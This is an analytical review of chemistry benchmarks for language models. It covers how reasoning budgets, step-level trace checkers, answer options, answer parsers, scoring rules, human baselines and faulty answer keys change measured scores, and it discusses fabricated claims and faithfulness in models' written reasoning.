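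GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in much more than reasoning, including size and training data. Varying how much a single model can reason avoids this problem. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at seven reasoning allowances and the average number of tokens it produced per question at each. The shortest-path column is for randomised SMILES, the puzzle column for exact data and the reaction column for canonical SMILES.

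| Allowance | Tokens produced | All questions | Shortest path | Halogen puzzle | Reaction prediction | Small NMR | 2D NMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 219 | 12.6% | 9% | 0% | 29% | 33% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 905 | 19.0% | 7% | 0% | 44% | 39% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 1,886 | 25.7% | 7% | 15% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| 4,096 | 4,536 | 37.9% | 31% | 65% | 53% | 65% | 2% |
| 8,192 | 12,009 | 54.8% | 56% | 95% | 56% | 89% | 18% |
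| 24,576 | 12,906 | 55.5% | 61% | 100% | 53% | 93% | 20% |
| 32,768 | 13,283 | 55.5% | 54% | 90% | 62% | 85% | 20% |

How much written reasoning helps depends strongly on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict many reaction products with very little reasoning, probably because recognising a familiar reaction takes few steps. Accuracy on the halogen puzzle stayed at zero until the reasoning allowance was large enough to set up and solve several equations. Shortest-path questions have a similar threshold. If a solution needs many steps, an allowance that covers only the first few may not improve accuracy at all.

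Gemini's accuracy levelled off from an allowance of 8,192 tokens. Quadrupling the allowance to 32,768 increased the number of tokens it produced by only 11%, so the plateau does not prove that more reasoning would have been useless. Runcie and colleagues also point out that the plateau began when the model stopped using the extra allowance.

o3-mini showed no plateau over its three settings, where it scored 27.2%, 43.4% and 56.7%. The gains did become more expensive. Moving from low to medium took about 6,000 more tokens per question and added 16 points, whereas moving from medium to high took another 11,500 and added 13.

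Gemini 2.5 Flash provides the most direct test because users can switch its reasoning off. It scored 3.4% with reasoning off, 20.8% with an allowance of 1,024 tokens and 35.0% with its largest allowance of 24,576. On the 46 small NMR problems, however, it solved fewer with 1,024 tokens (9) than with reasoning off (14), though it solved 27 with 8,192 tokens and 35 with 24,576. The drop from 14 to 9 could be due to chance, but the model may also have had to answer before finishing its analysis.

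Even these comparisons may overstate the benefit of writing. Developers train reasoning models to work with plenty of text, so a very tight limit puts them in an unfamiliar situation. An ordinary model trained to answer briefly might do better under the same limit.

Reasoning length also predicts success poorly across models. o3-mini produced an average of about 35,300 tokens on each 2D NMR problem and solved three of the 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 25,400 and solved ten.

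### Extra instructions for models that already reason

If a model already reasons in writing, a step-by-step prompt can only change how it writes its reasoning. In October 2026, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues tested such prompts on Resonance-8B, a small model they had trained to predict reaction products (*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, 2026).

Before further training, Qwen3-8B predicted 1.2% of 5,000 test products correctly. It first trained on reasoning that Kimi K3, a stronger open model, wrote for 40,000 reactions after being given the correct products. This raised accuracy to 31.0%. Two further stages, in which the model learned from its own attempts, raised it to 42.8%. The gains reflect both better knowledge of reactions and better reasoning, so they do not measure the value of written steps alone. Specialist programs already predict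 reaction products accurately without writing reasoning.

Aneesh and colleagues then added one of three instructions to the prompt: commit to the first well-supported answer, consider alternatives, or think more. The instructions changed how much the model wrote. After the first training stage, it averaged 451 tokens when told to commit, 488 without an instruction and 651 when told to think more. But no instruction improved accuracy at any stage, and most lowered it by up to about one point.

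Phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" were a poor sign of useful checking. The original Qwen3-8B used them in every reasoning text and still got almost everything wrong. The instruction to consider alternatives made them 2.4 times as frequent in Resonance-8B's writing after the first stage but did not improve accuracy.

Aneesh and colleagues followed each answer with a message saying it was wrong, whether or not it was. This lowered the fully trained model's accuracy by 9.2 points compared with a neutral request to review the answer. The message contained no chemical evidence, so a good solver would have ignored it. Revision did help in K-MSE, where a separate program scored each proposal against the NMR data.

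Repeated attempts may be a better use of extra computation than a longer single attempt. Aneesh and colleagues also had Resonance-8B predict each product nine times and took the most frequent answer. This way, the model from the first training stage matched or beat single answers from the final stage in eight of the ten largest reaction classes. The method could also help on ChemIQ, which Runcie and colleagues ran five times. For 38% of the questions, o3-mini at its highest setting answered correctly in some runs but not in others.

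Aneesh and colleagues tried the extra instructions only on Resonance-8B, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to stronger models. Resonance-8B had little practice in revising its reasoning because the texts it learned from contain few examples of it. On the same reactions, Claude Opus 5 scored 78.7% and GPT-6 Astra 63.0% zero-shot.

These studies also don't show how much the best current models gain from written reasoning in chemistry. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Testers can get a direct answer from such a model only by asking for one or by writing the first words of the answer themselves.

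A model with a reasoning switch could still answer the same chemistry questions under three conditions: forced to answer immediately, prompted to reason with the switch off, and reasoning with the switch on at several token budgets. For immediate answers, the 16-token limit that Ariel and colleagues used in mathematics would be too short for many of these questions. GPT-4o's atom-mapping answers in ChemIQ took more than 80 tokens without any reasoning, so the limit would have to depend on the length of the expected answer.

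## Checking the steps as well as the answer

Models often give better answers when they write out their reasoning, but most chemistry benchmarks mark only the answer. Even ChemInsight's depth score, which rewards progress through linked questions, is based on marks for answers. A model can therefore earn full marks even when its reasoning contains chemical errors.

A model might be asked to identify an unknown C4H8O2 whose proton NMR spectrum has a quartet at 4.1 ppm. It might write that the quartet comes from a CH2 group bonded to the carbonyl carbon, and then answer "ethyl acetate". The answer is correct, but in ethyl acetate the CH2 group is bonded to oxygen. The explanation fits methyl propanoate, and a chemist who applied it to the next spectrum could choose the wrong isomer.

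Such mismatches are common in some models. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, checked the functional groups that models mention in their reasoning. They counted a group as fabricated if it did not appear in the question, the model's answer or the reference molecule. Chem-R, an open model trained for chemical reasoning, wrote the right molecule for 41% of 3,300 text descriptions, but about three in ten of these correct answers came with at least one fabricated group. Its average fabrication score was almost the same for right answers (6.4 out of 100) as for wrong ones (6.8), so a correct answer is poor evidence of correct reasoning.

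### Three scores in ChemCoTBench-V2

*Beyond Chemical QA* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemCoTBench, which breaks chemistry problems into simple operations such as adding, deleting or substituting a group of atoms. It had 1,495 questions and still scored models mainly on their final answers.

Its successor, ChemCoTBench-V2, also scores the steps. *From Answers to States*, published in June 2026, describes 5,620 questions in 18 tasks, which cover understanding, editing and optimising molecules and predicting reactions. Each model has to fill in a fixed template of steps, and the completed template is called a trace. Every trace gets three separate scores:

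- The answer score measures whether the final answer is right.
- The format score measures whether the trace has all the required steps and fields, and whether they agree with one another. It does not test the chemistry.
- The chemistry score measures whether the contents of the steps are right. Rule checks use RDKit to test what the model wrote, and reference checks compare it with a stored solution.

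A small substitution shows what the rule checks test. The model has to replace the fluorine in c1cc(F)ccn1 with a pyrrolidine ring.

| Step | Correct entry | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Site and groups | Atom 3, a carbon; remove F, add N1CCCC1 | Atom 3 exists and is a carbon, and RDKit can read both groups |
| Size of the removed group | 1 heavy atom | The count is right |
| Size of the added group | 5 heavy atoms | The count is right |
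| Product | c1cc(N2CCCC2)ccn1 | RDKit can read the string |
| Heavy atoms | 7 before, 11 after, change +4 | Both counts and the subtraction are right |
| Rings | 1 before, 2 after, change +1 | Both counts and the subtraction are right |

If the model attached the pyrrolidine to the neighbouring carbon instead, the product would still have 11 heavy atoms and two rings, so it could pass every rule check. Only comparing it with the reference product would reveal the mistake. Wrong products probably do pass the rule checks in practice, since Qwen3.5 Plus passed all of them on 81% of substitutions but gave the right product on only 69%.

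When a model predicts one elementary step of a reaction, the checker tests whether atoms and charge are conserved. When the model optimises a molecule, the checker compares the molecule's scaffold (its rings and the chains that connect them, without side chains) before and after.

### Where the traces fail

The eight models' average score for following the format was at least 97% in every family of tasks. But they passed all the rule checks on only 65% of editing traces, 39% of reaction traces and 31% of understanding traces. The table shows their results on one editing task, adding a group to a molecule.

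| Model | Right product | Passed all rule checks | Passed all reference checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 92.3% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 66.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 86.0% | 79.0% |
| Doubao 2 Pro | 81.3% | 67.0% | 60.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.3% | 61.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3% | 20.3% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.7% | 34.7% | 23.7% |

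DeepSeek-V4 gave more correct products than Qwen3.5 Plus but passed far fewer checks. In at least 49% of cases, GPT-5.2 gave the correct product but failed one or more checks.

The checker also records which step failed. In additions and deletions, the most common failure was an inconsistent ring count (nearly 30% of traces), followed by an incorrect number of heavy atoms (about 17%). When models had to count rings of one type, 67% of traces failed at writing a search pattern for that ring and 50% gave the wrong total number of rings.

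In a published reaction example, Qwen3.5 Plus predicts the right product but names a different reaction type from the one in the reference. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would give it full marks.

A trace can fail a check without containing a chemistry mistake. In one task, models had to decide whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule. They answered correctly 86.9% of the time, but only 29.9% of their traces passed all the reference checks. The template requires a canonical SMILES for each molecule, and the rule checks require it to equal RDKit's output. A chemist can tell that two strings represent the same molecule without knowing how RDKit would write them.

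Another task asks the model to rank three sets of reaction conditions by expected yield. 99.4% of traces passed the rule checks, and 11.6% passed the reference checks. The rule checks mainly test whether the ranking is consistent with itself, so even a random order can pass. On average, the models put the best conditions first about 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The simplest explanation is that they did not know which conditions work best, though *From Answers to States* interprets the results as a failure to apply general chemical knowledge to the particular reaction.

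In four of the 11 reaction subtasks, no model passed all the reference checks on any question. One of these subtasks was predicting the product of the next elementary step. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right product 55% of the time and passed all the rule checks equally often, but it never passed all the reference checks in 200 questions. This suggests that at least one field was nearly impossible to match.

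### Two goals at once

In the optimisation tasks, a model must change a molecule to improve one or two properties. The physicochemical properties are solubility in water, logP (a measure of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water) and QED (a score for how much it resembles known drugs). The biological properties are predicted activities against three proteins. Each biological task with two properties combines one of these activities with solubility or logP.

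*From Answers to States* reports that models met each goal about 71% of the time but met both only 9.8% of the time for physicochemical pairs and 6.1% for biological ones. If success on the two goals were independent, models would meet both about half the time (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The paper concludes that models know useful changes for single properties but cannot coordinate several requirements.

That may be true, but the figures are inconsistent. If 71% of answers meet one goal and 71% of the same answers meet the other, at least 42% must meet both (71 + 71 − 100), however strongly the goals conflict. The joint scores therefore cannot describe the same answers under the same rule. The 71% may come from other answers, such as those to single-goal tasks, or the joint score may require larger improvements. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how badly models combine goals.

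Averaged over the eight models, success was 0.5% for the pair logP and solubility, and six models never succeeded. These two goals conflict because oily molecules tend to dissolve poorly in water. But models also did badly on pairs without such an obvious conflict, succeeding 16% of the time on logP and QED and 13% on QED and solubility. On the single-goal tasks, they improved each of the three properties 80% to 89% of the time. Combining goals seems to be hard for them, unless a stricter rule for joint success explains the difference.

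In optimisation, the scaffold step failed most often, at rates from 73% to 83%. *From Answers to States* treats these failures as evidence that models fail to keep the molecule stable. However, the checker tests whether the model's yes-or-no statement about the scaffold is true, so a model passes if it changes the scaffold and correctly reports the change. Random guessing would fail only half the time. The models may have answered almost every time that the scaffold was preserved, or the checker may have compared the scaffolds more strictly than the models did.

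### How reliable is the checker?

For every family except optimisation, one failed check fails the whole trace. Substitution involves about a dozen rule checks. A model that passed each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass all twelve only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). Tasks with more checks will tend to have lower scores, even if the model is equally accurate on each check. Optimisation instead uses the average of five checks, so its chemistry scores are not comparable with the others.

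The reference solutions are another source of uncertainty because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them after seeing the right answers. The researchers had already fixed the templates, and afterward they kept only solutions that passed the automatic checks and inspected or removed conflicting ones. A model that knows the answer can still write a plausible route to it that a chemist would not take.

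A valid route can fail the comparison if it differs from the reference solution. For example, the condition-ranking task has nine permitted reaction classes, including "acylation" and "protection". A chemist who attaches an acetyl group to a nitrogen to protect it could reasonably choose either. Optimisation avoids this problem because the checker does not compare its traces with a reference solution.

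To test the checker, three chemists independently judged the steps of 300 traces and settled disagreements by majority vote. The checker agreed with their verdict on 87.4% of steps, nearly as often as the chemists agreed with one another (90.1%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 between the checker and the chemists' verdict and 0.79 among the chemists.

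Its verdicts on whole traces are probably less reliable, because it could misjudge any of the several steps in each trace. The disagreements were concentrated in optimisation, condition ranking and retrosynthesis, where several routes can be valid. Scores for editing and ring counting are therefore more trustworthy than scores for those three tasks.

### Correct steps that lead to the wrong molecule

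A checker can also intervene while a model is working. In *MolLean*, Li and Bian (2026) designed a language in which the model builds or changes a molecule through formal operations. The software carries out valid operations and rejects invalid ones, such as a bond that would give an atom too many neighbours. In one version, the model could revise a rejected trace up to eight times.

This helped Qwen3.6-27B on all 12 tasks. Its accuracy in writing molecules from descriptions rose from 18.1% with ordinary chain-of-thought to 33.1%. But most of the traces that passed the checks still led to the wrong molecule:

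| 3,300 descriptions | Right molecule | Wrong molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Trace passed | 1,075 | 1,533 |
| Trace failed or missing | 17 | 675 |

In each of the 1,533 traces, every operation was valid, but the resulting molecule did not match the description. For example, a model can correctly add a hydroxyl group where the description requires an amine. The checker tests only the operations and claims that the model writes down, so it can pass a trace in which the model misunderstood the question or left out a requirement.

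Extra revisions mainly increased the share of traces that passed. In retrosynthesis, that share rose from 57.4% after two revisions to 88.2% after eight, while accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 20.8%.

### SUPERChem and expert checkpoints

Peking University released SUPERChem in December 2025. Its 500 questions come from non-public exams and adapted research papers, and cover structures, reactions, calculations and experiments. Each question has an expert solution with checkpoints, the main points a good solution should reach. A measure called Reasoning Path Fidelity compares a model's written reasoning with these checkpoints to separate understanding from lucky guesses.

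This approach can cover open-ended arguments that a chemistry program cannot check, such as why one reaction mechanism is more likely than another. But a person or a model has to judge whether free text reaches a checkpoint, which is less clear-cut than counting the rings in a molecule. The error analysis in *MolecularIQ* had a similar problem, because a language model graded the 300 reasoning traces and chemists checked only some of its grades.

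The human baseline comes from 174 undergraduates. Second-year chemistry majors at the university averaged 40.3% on a closed-book test, slightly above the best model in the original evaluation. The newer scores below come from *Seed2.0*, a page by ByteDance Seed, which develops the Seed models, and from its April update.

| Solver | Results from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year chemistry students | December 2025 | 40.3% |
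| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | December 2025 | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high setting | February 2026 | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high setting | February 2026 | 58.0% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | February 2026 | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 43.2% |
| Seed2.0 Lite, updated version | April 2026 | 55.0% |

The newer models clearly scored above the student average, but the test conditions may have differed. ByteDance Seed used the text-only version of the questions, while SUPERChem also has a version with images. The questions had been public for some months, so newer models may have seen some in training. A second table on the February page lists Seed2.0 Pro at 53%, so small differences between models mean little.

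Mercor, an AI company, lists a top score of 74.7% on its *SUPERChem* leaderboard, without a date or the name of the model. Mercor says it scores the reasoning path as well as the answer, so this figure may not be comparable with the accuracies in the table.

ByteDance's tables contain no path scores, so they show progress only on final answers. In the original evaluation, DeepSeek-V3.1-Think had a lower path score than models of similar accuracy. Peking University attributes this to the model taking shortcuts instead of deducing carefully. The model could also have used a valid method that the experts did not write down, or left out obvious steps.

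SUPERChem also records the first checkpoint that a model misses. Models most often went wrong when they had to predict a product's structure, explain a reaction mechanism or relate a molecule's structure to its activity. Knowing where a model first goes wrong is more useful to developers than a single score, although a model may miss a checkpoint because its explanation left something out rather than because it lacked the knowledge.

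### Did the written steps produce the answer?

Neither ChemCoTBench-V2 nor SUPERChem can show whether a model's written steps are the ones that produced its answer, because both compare finished text with a standard. A model may reach an answer first and then write an explanation for it. In ChemCoTBench-V2, four of the eight models ran in a reasoning mode, so they could solve the problem before filling in the template.

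The order of the template adds to the problem. In a substitution, the model writes the product before it counts the product's atoms and rings, so a mistake in those counts makes the trace wrong but cannot have affected the product.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues edited Chem-R's reasoning on problems it had originally solved, then had the model answer again.

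| Change to Chem-R's reasoning | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Replace a functional group's name with a synonym | 2.3% |
| Replace it with the name of a wrong group | 7% |
| Replace the whole reasoning with text from another problem | about 30% |

The functional groups named in the reasoning therefore had little influence on the answer. On 669 problems, a wrong group in the reasoning made 5.1% of the answers wrong, while the same change in the question made 41.3% wrong. Chem-R apparently relied much more on the question than on its own description of the chemistry.

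Partial structures in the reasoning mattered more. Chem-R often writes parts of a SMILES string before giving its answer. When Li and colleagues corrupted these drafts in cases where they did not yet contain the whole answer, 11.5% of right answers became wrong. They conclude that the model uses its reasoning as a scratchpad, where some notes help it build the molecule but many surrounding statements are unreliable.

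This evidence comes from small open models with special training in chemistry, and the strongest general models may use their reasoning differently. Researchers can run such tests only on models whose reasoning they can edit.

Li and Bian's language connects the steps to the answer more directly, because the software reads the answer from the molecule that the accepted operations built. But a model can also introduce a complete candidate molecule in a single operation, and the trace then does not show how the model chose that candidate.

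Training can raise a model's score for its steps without much effect on its answers. Li and colleagues trained Chem-R further, rewarding it for a right answer only if its reasoning contained no fabricated groups. The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, while performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

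## How questions and scoring change the conclusion

A model's score for final answers can also rise or fall by 20 points or more when the test designer adds answer options, supplies a molecular formula or changes the program that reads the answers.

### Answer options

The best-known weakness of multiple-choice questions is guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is:

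k + (1 − k) / 4

OpenAI's o1 scored 76% on the multiple-choice questions in ChemPro's hardest tier, which come from an exam with four options per question. If o1 solved some of these questions and guessed at random among the four options on the rest, it solved 68% of them. If it could always rule out two wrong options before guessing, half of its guesses would be right, and the same score would mean it solved only 52%.

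Multiple-choice options can also remove the hardest part of a question that asks for a molecule's structure. Suppose a test gives the spectra of an unknown C4H8O2 and offers ethyl acetate, methyl propanoate, butanoic acid and propyl formate. Only ethyl acetate has a quartet near 4.1 ppm, so the solver can ignore the rest of the data. Without the options, the solver has to find the structure among dozens of isomers.

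In calculation questions, a list of options can lead a solver with a wrong result to the correct answer. If 12.0 g of acetic acid gives ethyl acetate at a yield of 75%, the product weighs 13.2 g. A solver who forgets the yield gets 17.6 g, but if the options are 4.4, 8.8, 13.2 and 24.0 g, the nearest is the correct 13.2 g. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) documents this behaviour on problems that models answered both with options and by writing code. Where the code gave a badly wrong value, the model's multiple-choice response often contained the same value, followed by the closest option. In some responses, the model noted that its computed value was not on the list.

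Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave models the same science questions with and without answer options. They used GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and kept the 126 questions that two human graders considered specific enough to have a single answer without the options. Without the options, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best models scored about 60%. The ranking also changed, with Llama-4 Scout and WizardLM 2, for example, dropping several places.

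Random guessing cannot explain the whole fall in scores. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without guessing would gain 10 percentage points by guessing among four options on the rest. To gain 20 points, it would have to answer half of those remaining questions correctly, the rate expected if it ruled out two wrong options each time and guessed between the other two. The figures combine physics, biology and chemistry, so the effect in chemistry alone could be larger or smaller.

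Models can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Question writers often make wrong options by altering the right one, so the right option can be the one that most resembles the rest. In the list propan-1-ol, propan-2-ol, propanal and butan-2-ol, for example, propan-2-ol has the most in common with the others, so it is a good guess whatever the question was.

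Comparing different questions in the two formats is less informative. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers published in *Nature*, reports that models did better on the multiple-choice questions than on the exact-answer questions. But the two formats also had different entry rules. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an exact-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong in a preliminary test, while a multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model got it right.

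### Finding the answer in the response

ChemIQ requires short answers, which avoids these problems but creates another, because a program has to find the answer in the model's response. DeepSeek-R1 often didn't follow the requested format, so Runcie and colleagues added a parser that searches a response for text that looks like an answer. This raised the model's score from 24% to 50%, a gain of more than 200 correct answers, mostly on numerical and atom-mapping questions.

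DeepSeek-R1's responses were the same with and without the parser. Without the parser, the model seems less than half as capable as o3-mini, which scored 57%, but with it the two are fairly close. The score with the parser is a better measure of chemical ability, while the score without it is relevant to anyone who wants to feed the output directly into other software.

A parser can also extract the wrong answer from a response. If a model counts 8, 9 and 6 carbons in three parts of a molecule and gives a total of 23, a parser that takes the first number will read 8 as the answer.

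Some answer formats are especially awkward for chemistry. Hu and colleagues require answers in JSON, a structured text format in which the backslash has a special function. SMILES also uses backslashes, to show on which side of a double bond a group lies. A model therefore has to double every backslash when it writes a SMILES string in JSON. If it doesn't, a program may be unable to read the answer even when the structure is correct.

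### Strict and lenient marking

Suppose the right answer is ethyl acetate, CCOC(=O)C, and a model outputs methyl propanoate, CCC(=O)OC. Exact-match scoring gives this answer no credit. The Tanimoto similarity between the two molecules depends on which structural features the program counts.

One simple choice is to count every different chain of two to four bonded heavy atoms. Ethyl acetate has nine: C–C, C–O, C=O, C–C–O, C–O–C, C–C=O, O–C=O, C–C–O–C and C–O–C=O. Methyl propanoate has the same nine plus C–C–C, C–C–C–O and C–C–C=O. The molecules therefore share nine features out of twelve, a similarity of 0.75. Other rules give other marks for the same answer:

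| Scoring rule | Mark for methyl propanoate |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| Right molecular formula | Pass |
| Tanimoto, chains of up to four atoms | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Tanimoto, chains of up to five atoms | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Tanimoto, Morgan fingerprint reaching two bonds from each atom | 7/21 = 0.33 |
| Top-2 accuracy, if ethyl acetate was the second candidate | Pass |

A similarity score is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the molecular fingerprint used to calculate it. Even then, the score does not show whether the model identified the compound. A chemist trying to identify a compound needs an exact match, but one looking for a starting point might be satisfied with a similar structure.

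Reporting both scores is more informative. On the 34 AstraZeneca molecules, Espejo Morales and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6's first answer was right 20.6% of the time and had an average similarity of 0.63. Right answers count as 1, so the wrong ones must have averaged about 0.53:

(0.63 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206) ≈ 0.53

On the much easier teaching spectra, Kimi's answers had an average similarity to the target of 0.90, and its wrong answers averaged about 0.48. Its wrong answers on the AstraZeneca molecules were about equally close to the target, though there were far more of them. Some wrong answers may have had the right atoms and bonds but the wrong stereochemistry, which many fingerprints ignore.

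Changing how many answers are scored per molecule can reverse a ranking. On the 15 molecules of the Alberts set, Kimi's first answer was right more often than the graduate students' (71.1% against 66.7%), but the students led by 84.5% to 77.8% when any of the first five answers could count. Each gap equals one molecule or less.

ChemIQ accepts any name that OPSIN converts back to the right structure, even if the name breaks IUPAC conventions. For example, the standard name 1-bromo-2-chlorobenzene lists the halogens alphabetically, while "1-chloro-2-bromobenzene" doesn't but describes the same molecule. A comparison with the single name in PubChem, which a program called Lexichem generates, would reject the second name. Runcie and colleagues accept it because it reflects the same understanding of the molecule. This rule suits a test of whether models can read structures, but a test of the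 IUPAC rules themselves would have to be stricter.

Scores on numerical questions also depend on how closely an answer must match. Baranwal and Vyas score ChemPro's calculations twice, once by exact match and once with a tolerance of 10% of the average of the model's answer and the correct one. For example, when 9.0 g of water reacts with sodium, the calculated volume of hydrogen at 25 °C and 1 bar is 6.19 litres, or 6.20 if the solver rounds the molar mass of water to 18. An exact comparison to two decimals treats one of these as wrong. The tolerance accepts both, but it also accepts 5.67 litres, which a solver would get by overlooking the stated temperature and using 0 °C.

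A language model usually has to grade written explanations. Chandak and colleagues found that these graders are much more reliable when given a reference answer. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it, where 1 is perfect agreement. On science questions, graders without a reference mostly erred by accepting wrong answers.

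These results apply to questions with a single correct answer. Hu and colleagues also give their judge a reference, but ChemInsight includes questions about why a reaction takes an unexpected course, and such questions may have several good explanations. They acknowledge that correct reasoning may be scored incorrectly if it differs from the reference.

### What the solver is told

Including the molecular formula in a question can affect the score more than the choice of model does. In the NMR problems of Sharlin and colleagues, including it roughly tripled o1's score on proton data. This is realistic for laboratories that have a high-resolution mass spectrum, but the higher score applies only to them.

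Telling the model the starting material narrows the search further. Doing so more than doubled the share of correct first answers from the Stanford group's specialised model. A test that supplies a starting material measures whether a model can identify the product of a known reaction. This is a common task in synthesis, but it differs from identifying an unknown substance from a plant or a river.

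A question's wording can also contain hints. ChemInsight's problems begin with a paragraph of background knowledge. In one problem, the background is that certain iodine compounds tend to leave a molecule during a reaction, and the task is to identify the product of such a reaction. Because this background suggests a product without iodine, the question includes a hint that the product still contains it. The question would probably be harder without the hint.

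Simulated spectra usually make a test easier because they lack the impurities and other irregularities of real measurements. In the comparison by Espejo Morales and colleagues, a specialist model by Marvin Alberts and colleagues identified 50.3% of the measured teaching spectra after training on simulated spectra. Further training on measured spectra raised this to 69.1%.

The other, MMST, had trained only on simulated data and got none of its first answers right on the measured AstraZeneca spectra. Even a version trained on the test molecules reached only 31%. A high score on simulated spectra is therefore weak evidence about performance on measured ones. Language models might adapt better because they can reason about an unexpected peak, but that needs testing on measured data.

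Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms that give identical spectra under ordinary NMR conditions. If a test requires the right form, even a perfect solver has to guess and will be wrong half the time on these molecules. If they make up a quarter of the test, the highest score a solver can expect is 87.5%. Espejo Morales and colleagues still mark every stereochemical error as wrong, partly because chemists can tell mirror-image forms apart with special solvents.

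ChemIQ's prompts tell models to leave out stereochemistry. This avoids penalising models when they lack the information to determine it, but it also means the benchmark doesn't test whether they can infer stereochemistry from NMR data. Ordinary NMR can often distinguish stereoisomers that are not mirror images.

ChefNMR, another specialist model, identified 56.0% of the teaching spectra under the lenient stereochemistry rule, while Kimi K2.6 identified 80.9% under the strict one. The difference in rules favored ChefNMR, so it cannot explain Kimi's lead.

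### Human baselines

A human score provides a point of reference only if readers know who took the test and under what conditions. The human scores in chemistry benchmarks come from very different groups:

| Test | People | Conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolPuzzle | Six doctoral candidates | One puzzle each, 20 minutes | 66.7% |
| Alberts set | Graduate students | 15 molecules, with infrared spectra as well as NMR | 66.7% |
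| SUPERChem | Second-year chemistry students | Closed book | 40.3% |
| ChemInsight | "Experts", number not reported | Not reported | 36.3% |
| ChemPro | Top 100 candidates in the original exams | Did not take ChemPro | 97–100% |

Both scores are 66.7%, but they have little else in common. Baranwal and Vyas call their reference an "indirect proxy" and use it as an upper bound on what students can master.

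Allowing tools can reverse the result of a comparison between chemists and models. Few chemists could write the SMILES of quinine from memory, but anyone with a drawing program or a database can produce it in a minute. If a test banned these tools, the best models in ChemInsight's diagnosis set, which translated more than half of the common names correctly, might well beat most chemists. The right comparison depends on the decision it is meant to inform. For example, an employer choosing between a chemist and a model should let both use their normal tools.

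### What eight successes out of eight can prove

Claude Opus 4.7 identified all eight of the simpler compounds in Kamber's NMR test. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a margin of zero for a perfect score, which is too optimistic. A better method is to calculate the highest true failure rate that would not make eight successes in a row very unlikely.

If the model fails on a share f of such compounds, the chance of eight successes is (1 − f)⁸. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% limit:

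f = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A model that fails on nearly a third of such compounds would still have a 5% chance of a perfect result. The limit falls slowly as the test grows:

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

Opus 4.7 attempted each compound three times and succeeded all 24 times. It would be a mistake to put 24 into the formula, which would lower the limit to 12%, because a model that can solve a compound once will probably solve it again. Repeated attempts mainly show how consistent the model is on those eight compounds. The calculation also assumes that the compounds are a random sample, but Kamber's came from a few related families, so the results are even weaker evidence about other kinds of molecule.

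A score on one part of a large benchmark also has a larger margin of error, because it is based on fewer questions. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, with a margin of 1.7 points. Chemistry makes up 7% of the exam, or about 175 questions. If GPT-5 were equally accurate on those, the margin for its chemistry score would be about 6.4 points.

When two models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question helps show whether one is better. Runcie and colleagues do this with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model solved and the other did not. Suppose one model solves 10 of 50 questions and another solves the same 10 plus three more. If the models were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance (0.5³) that all three differences favoured the second model, so this is still weak evidence that it is better.

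### When the answer key is wrong

A model can also lose marks for a correct answer if the benchmark's answer key is wrong. In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse gave a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

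One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that published figures for the noble gases on Earth do not include it. A model that answered radon would have been marked wrong.

The way questions were selected for the exam probably contributed to such errors. Its organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%. The 80% is realistic, since only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts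 passed the filter.

Human reviewers were supposed to catch the errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

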